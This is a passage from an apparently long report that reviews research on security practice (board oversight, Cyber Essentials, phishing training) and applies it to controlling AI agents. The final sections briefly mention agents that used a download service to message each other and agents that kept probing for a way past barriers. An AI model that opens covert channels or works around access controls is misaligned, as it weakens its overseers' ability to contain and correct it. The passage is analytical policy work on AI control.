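The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches could also have affected the groups. When a hospital chain had a breach, they counted it at every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals used a patient index shared across the chain. They counted 515 breaches from 2005 to 2010, whereas Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with a breach in the same period. The yearly total in Angst and colleagues' data rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, which may be partly due to a few breaches at large chains.

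The distinction between security on paper and security in practice is still plausible. *Where is IT in Information Security?* studied 260 listed US companies over eight years and found that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless companies also raise awareness of threats. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied hospitals that had attested to meeting government requirements for electronic records and found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

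### When oversight goes with more reported breaches

A company whose board pays more attention to security may report more breaches. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) covers breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a technology committee on their board were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Young committees and breaches by outsiders accounted for most of the difference, and the link weakened as committees became more established.

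The committees probably don't cause the breaches. Companies often tighten oversight after an incident, and closer monitoring reveals more incidents. In *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, Xu, Liu and Li (2023) found that companies with technology committees identified breaches faster, which supports the idea that these companies notice more breaches. The researchers had not yet ruled out other differences between the companies as the explanation.

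Suppose a company has one new breach every year, and four earlier breaches are still undetected when its board creates a committee. If the committee finds all four in its first year, the company reports five breaches that year and one in each of the next three. A researcher who compared the first year with a similar company that had no committee would conclude that oversight was harmful. Comparing the later years with the first, another researcher might credit the committee with an 80% fall, even though the rate of new breaches never changed.

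By contrast, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers breaches from 2005 to 2017, links chief executives with IT expertise to fewer breaches. Such executives may make better security decisions, but companies that hire them may also differ in other ways. These studies give AI companies a reason to record when each form of oversight began and to expect a temporary rise in reports afterward.

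### Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, protection against malware and prompt updates. Companies need the certificate to bid for some government contracts. In an earlier assessment, the controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the relevant software flaws.

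The 98.5% figure comes from a study of four invented companies, so it doesn't measure the share of real attacks that certification prevents. The researchers drew 200 known flaws at random, judged that 137 could affect at least one of the companies, and assumed that the companies installed updates on time. As Woods and Seymour point out, real companies often don't, and real attackers choose the flaws that are most useful to them.

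In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied real breaches. A security company gave them 50 incident reports, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of those 45, they drew a tree of the events that led to the breach and marked where a control could have interrupted them. In a ransomware attack by the group Black Basta, for example, secure configuration or access control could have stopped the attackers from getting in.

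The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at an early stage. Once attackers were further inside a network, organisations often needed other measures, such as back-ups, staff awareness, and logging and monitoring. This is a good reason to combine preventive controls with detection, because each is useful at a different point in an attack.

This research is weaker evidence of how many breaches the certificate prevents, because the researchers worked with hindsight and studied only organisations that had been breached, as in the survey of 52 AI incidents.

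### A randomised trial of phishing training

Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails, modelled on real ones that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Anyone who falls for one sees a page of training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this training at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The researchers sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months.

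The training had little effect. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7% lower. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between recently completing annual security training and falling for the emails. One reason may be that few employees paid attention. HR Dive reports that about 75% spent a minute or less on the training material, and a third closed the page without engaging with it.

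Even a reduction of 1.7 percentage points would do little against an attacker who needs only one victim. If the attacker emails 100 employees and each independently has a 10% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one is fooled is more than 99.9%. It is still more than 99.9% if training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%.

The trial also gives reason to be cautious about the insurance figures. In Marsh's data, organisations with security training were 1.76 times less likely to file a claim. Training may prevent losses in ways the trial didn't measure, such as by encouraging staff to report suspicious messages, but a simpler explanation is that careful organisations are more likely to train their staff. The trial compared employees at the same organisation, so differences between organisations couldn't affect its result.

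Other kinds of training might work better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises earlier field experiments, including one with 355 university students and staff. In that experiment, people trained to pause and think about a message fell for phishing less often than people given rule-based training or no training. The experiment was much smaller than the one in San Diego, and both measured responses to fake emails, not breaches.

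### How far the results apply to AI agents

Of the findings on ordinary computer security, the case for limiting access applies best to AI. Some recent AI incidents involved ordinary weaknesses, such as the guessable passwords and exposed login details in Google's case and the internet connection that Anthropic's partner left open. Marsh ranked hardening and controls on privileged access above monitoring, and these incidents suggest the same order for AI, with limits on what agents can reach put in place before relying on a monitor to stop them.

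The effects Marsh found are unlikely to be the same size for AI agents. A company loses little by removing an unused network service, but an agent may need the access that makes it dangerous. OpenAI's agents, for example, needed the download service that they also used to post messages to each other.

Patching has no close equivalent for an AI agent's behaviour. A software patch can permanently close a particular flaw, whereas retraining a model or classifier usually makes a failure less likely and may change other behaviour. Marsh found fewer claims among organisations that patched severe flaws within seven days, but seven days is far too slow a response to an attack that spreads in seconds.

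AI could also change how well the findings on ordinary security hold. Woods and Seymour cite research showing that attackers have exploited only about 5% of known software flaws, partly because writing a working attack takes effort. The agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test were trying to automate that work. If AI makes it easier, attackers may exploit flaws they previously ignored, and companies may have to patch more flaws, and patch them sooner, to stay as well protected.

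Most insurance and breach research is about attacks, but AI agents can cause damage without an attacker. Studies of attackers may therefore underestimate how well a fixed barrier works against accidents, since an agent that makes a mistake isn't necessarily trying to get around it. These studies are a better guide to cases like the Hugging Face breach, where agents kept looking for a way through.

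AI models also change faster than the organisations in the older studies. Angst and colleagues found that hospitals took at least a year to benefit from integrating security into their work. By then, an AI company's agents may behave differently from the ones it designed its controls for. Rules that don't depend on a particular model, such as those on who may switch off an agent, should last longer than a classifier trained on one model's failures.

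Human attention is a problem in both fields. The San Diego employees mostly skipped their training, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Both results suggest that organisations shouldn't rely on people to notice a rare danger among many routine messages. Instructions to AI agents may work differently from staff training, because a company can change them for every copy of an agent at once and test the result the same day.

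Researchers studying AI laws could also measure outcomes using reports from victims instead of the companies under the law, as Romanosky and colleagues did with identity theft. The FTC had begun collecting those reports in 1999, before California's law took effect. Similar reports for AI would be harder to collect, because people often don't know that an AI system was involved in what happened to them. But a government could start collecting complaints from people and organisations harmed by AI before a new law takes effect, and keep the same definitions afterwards.
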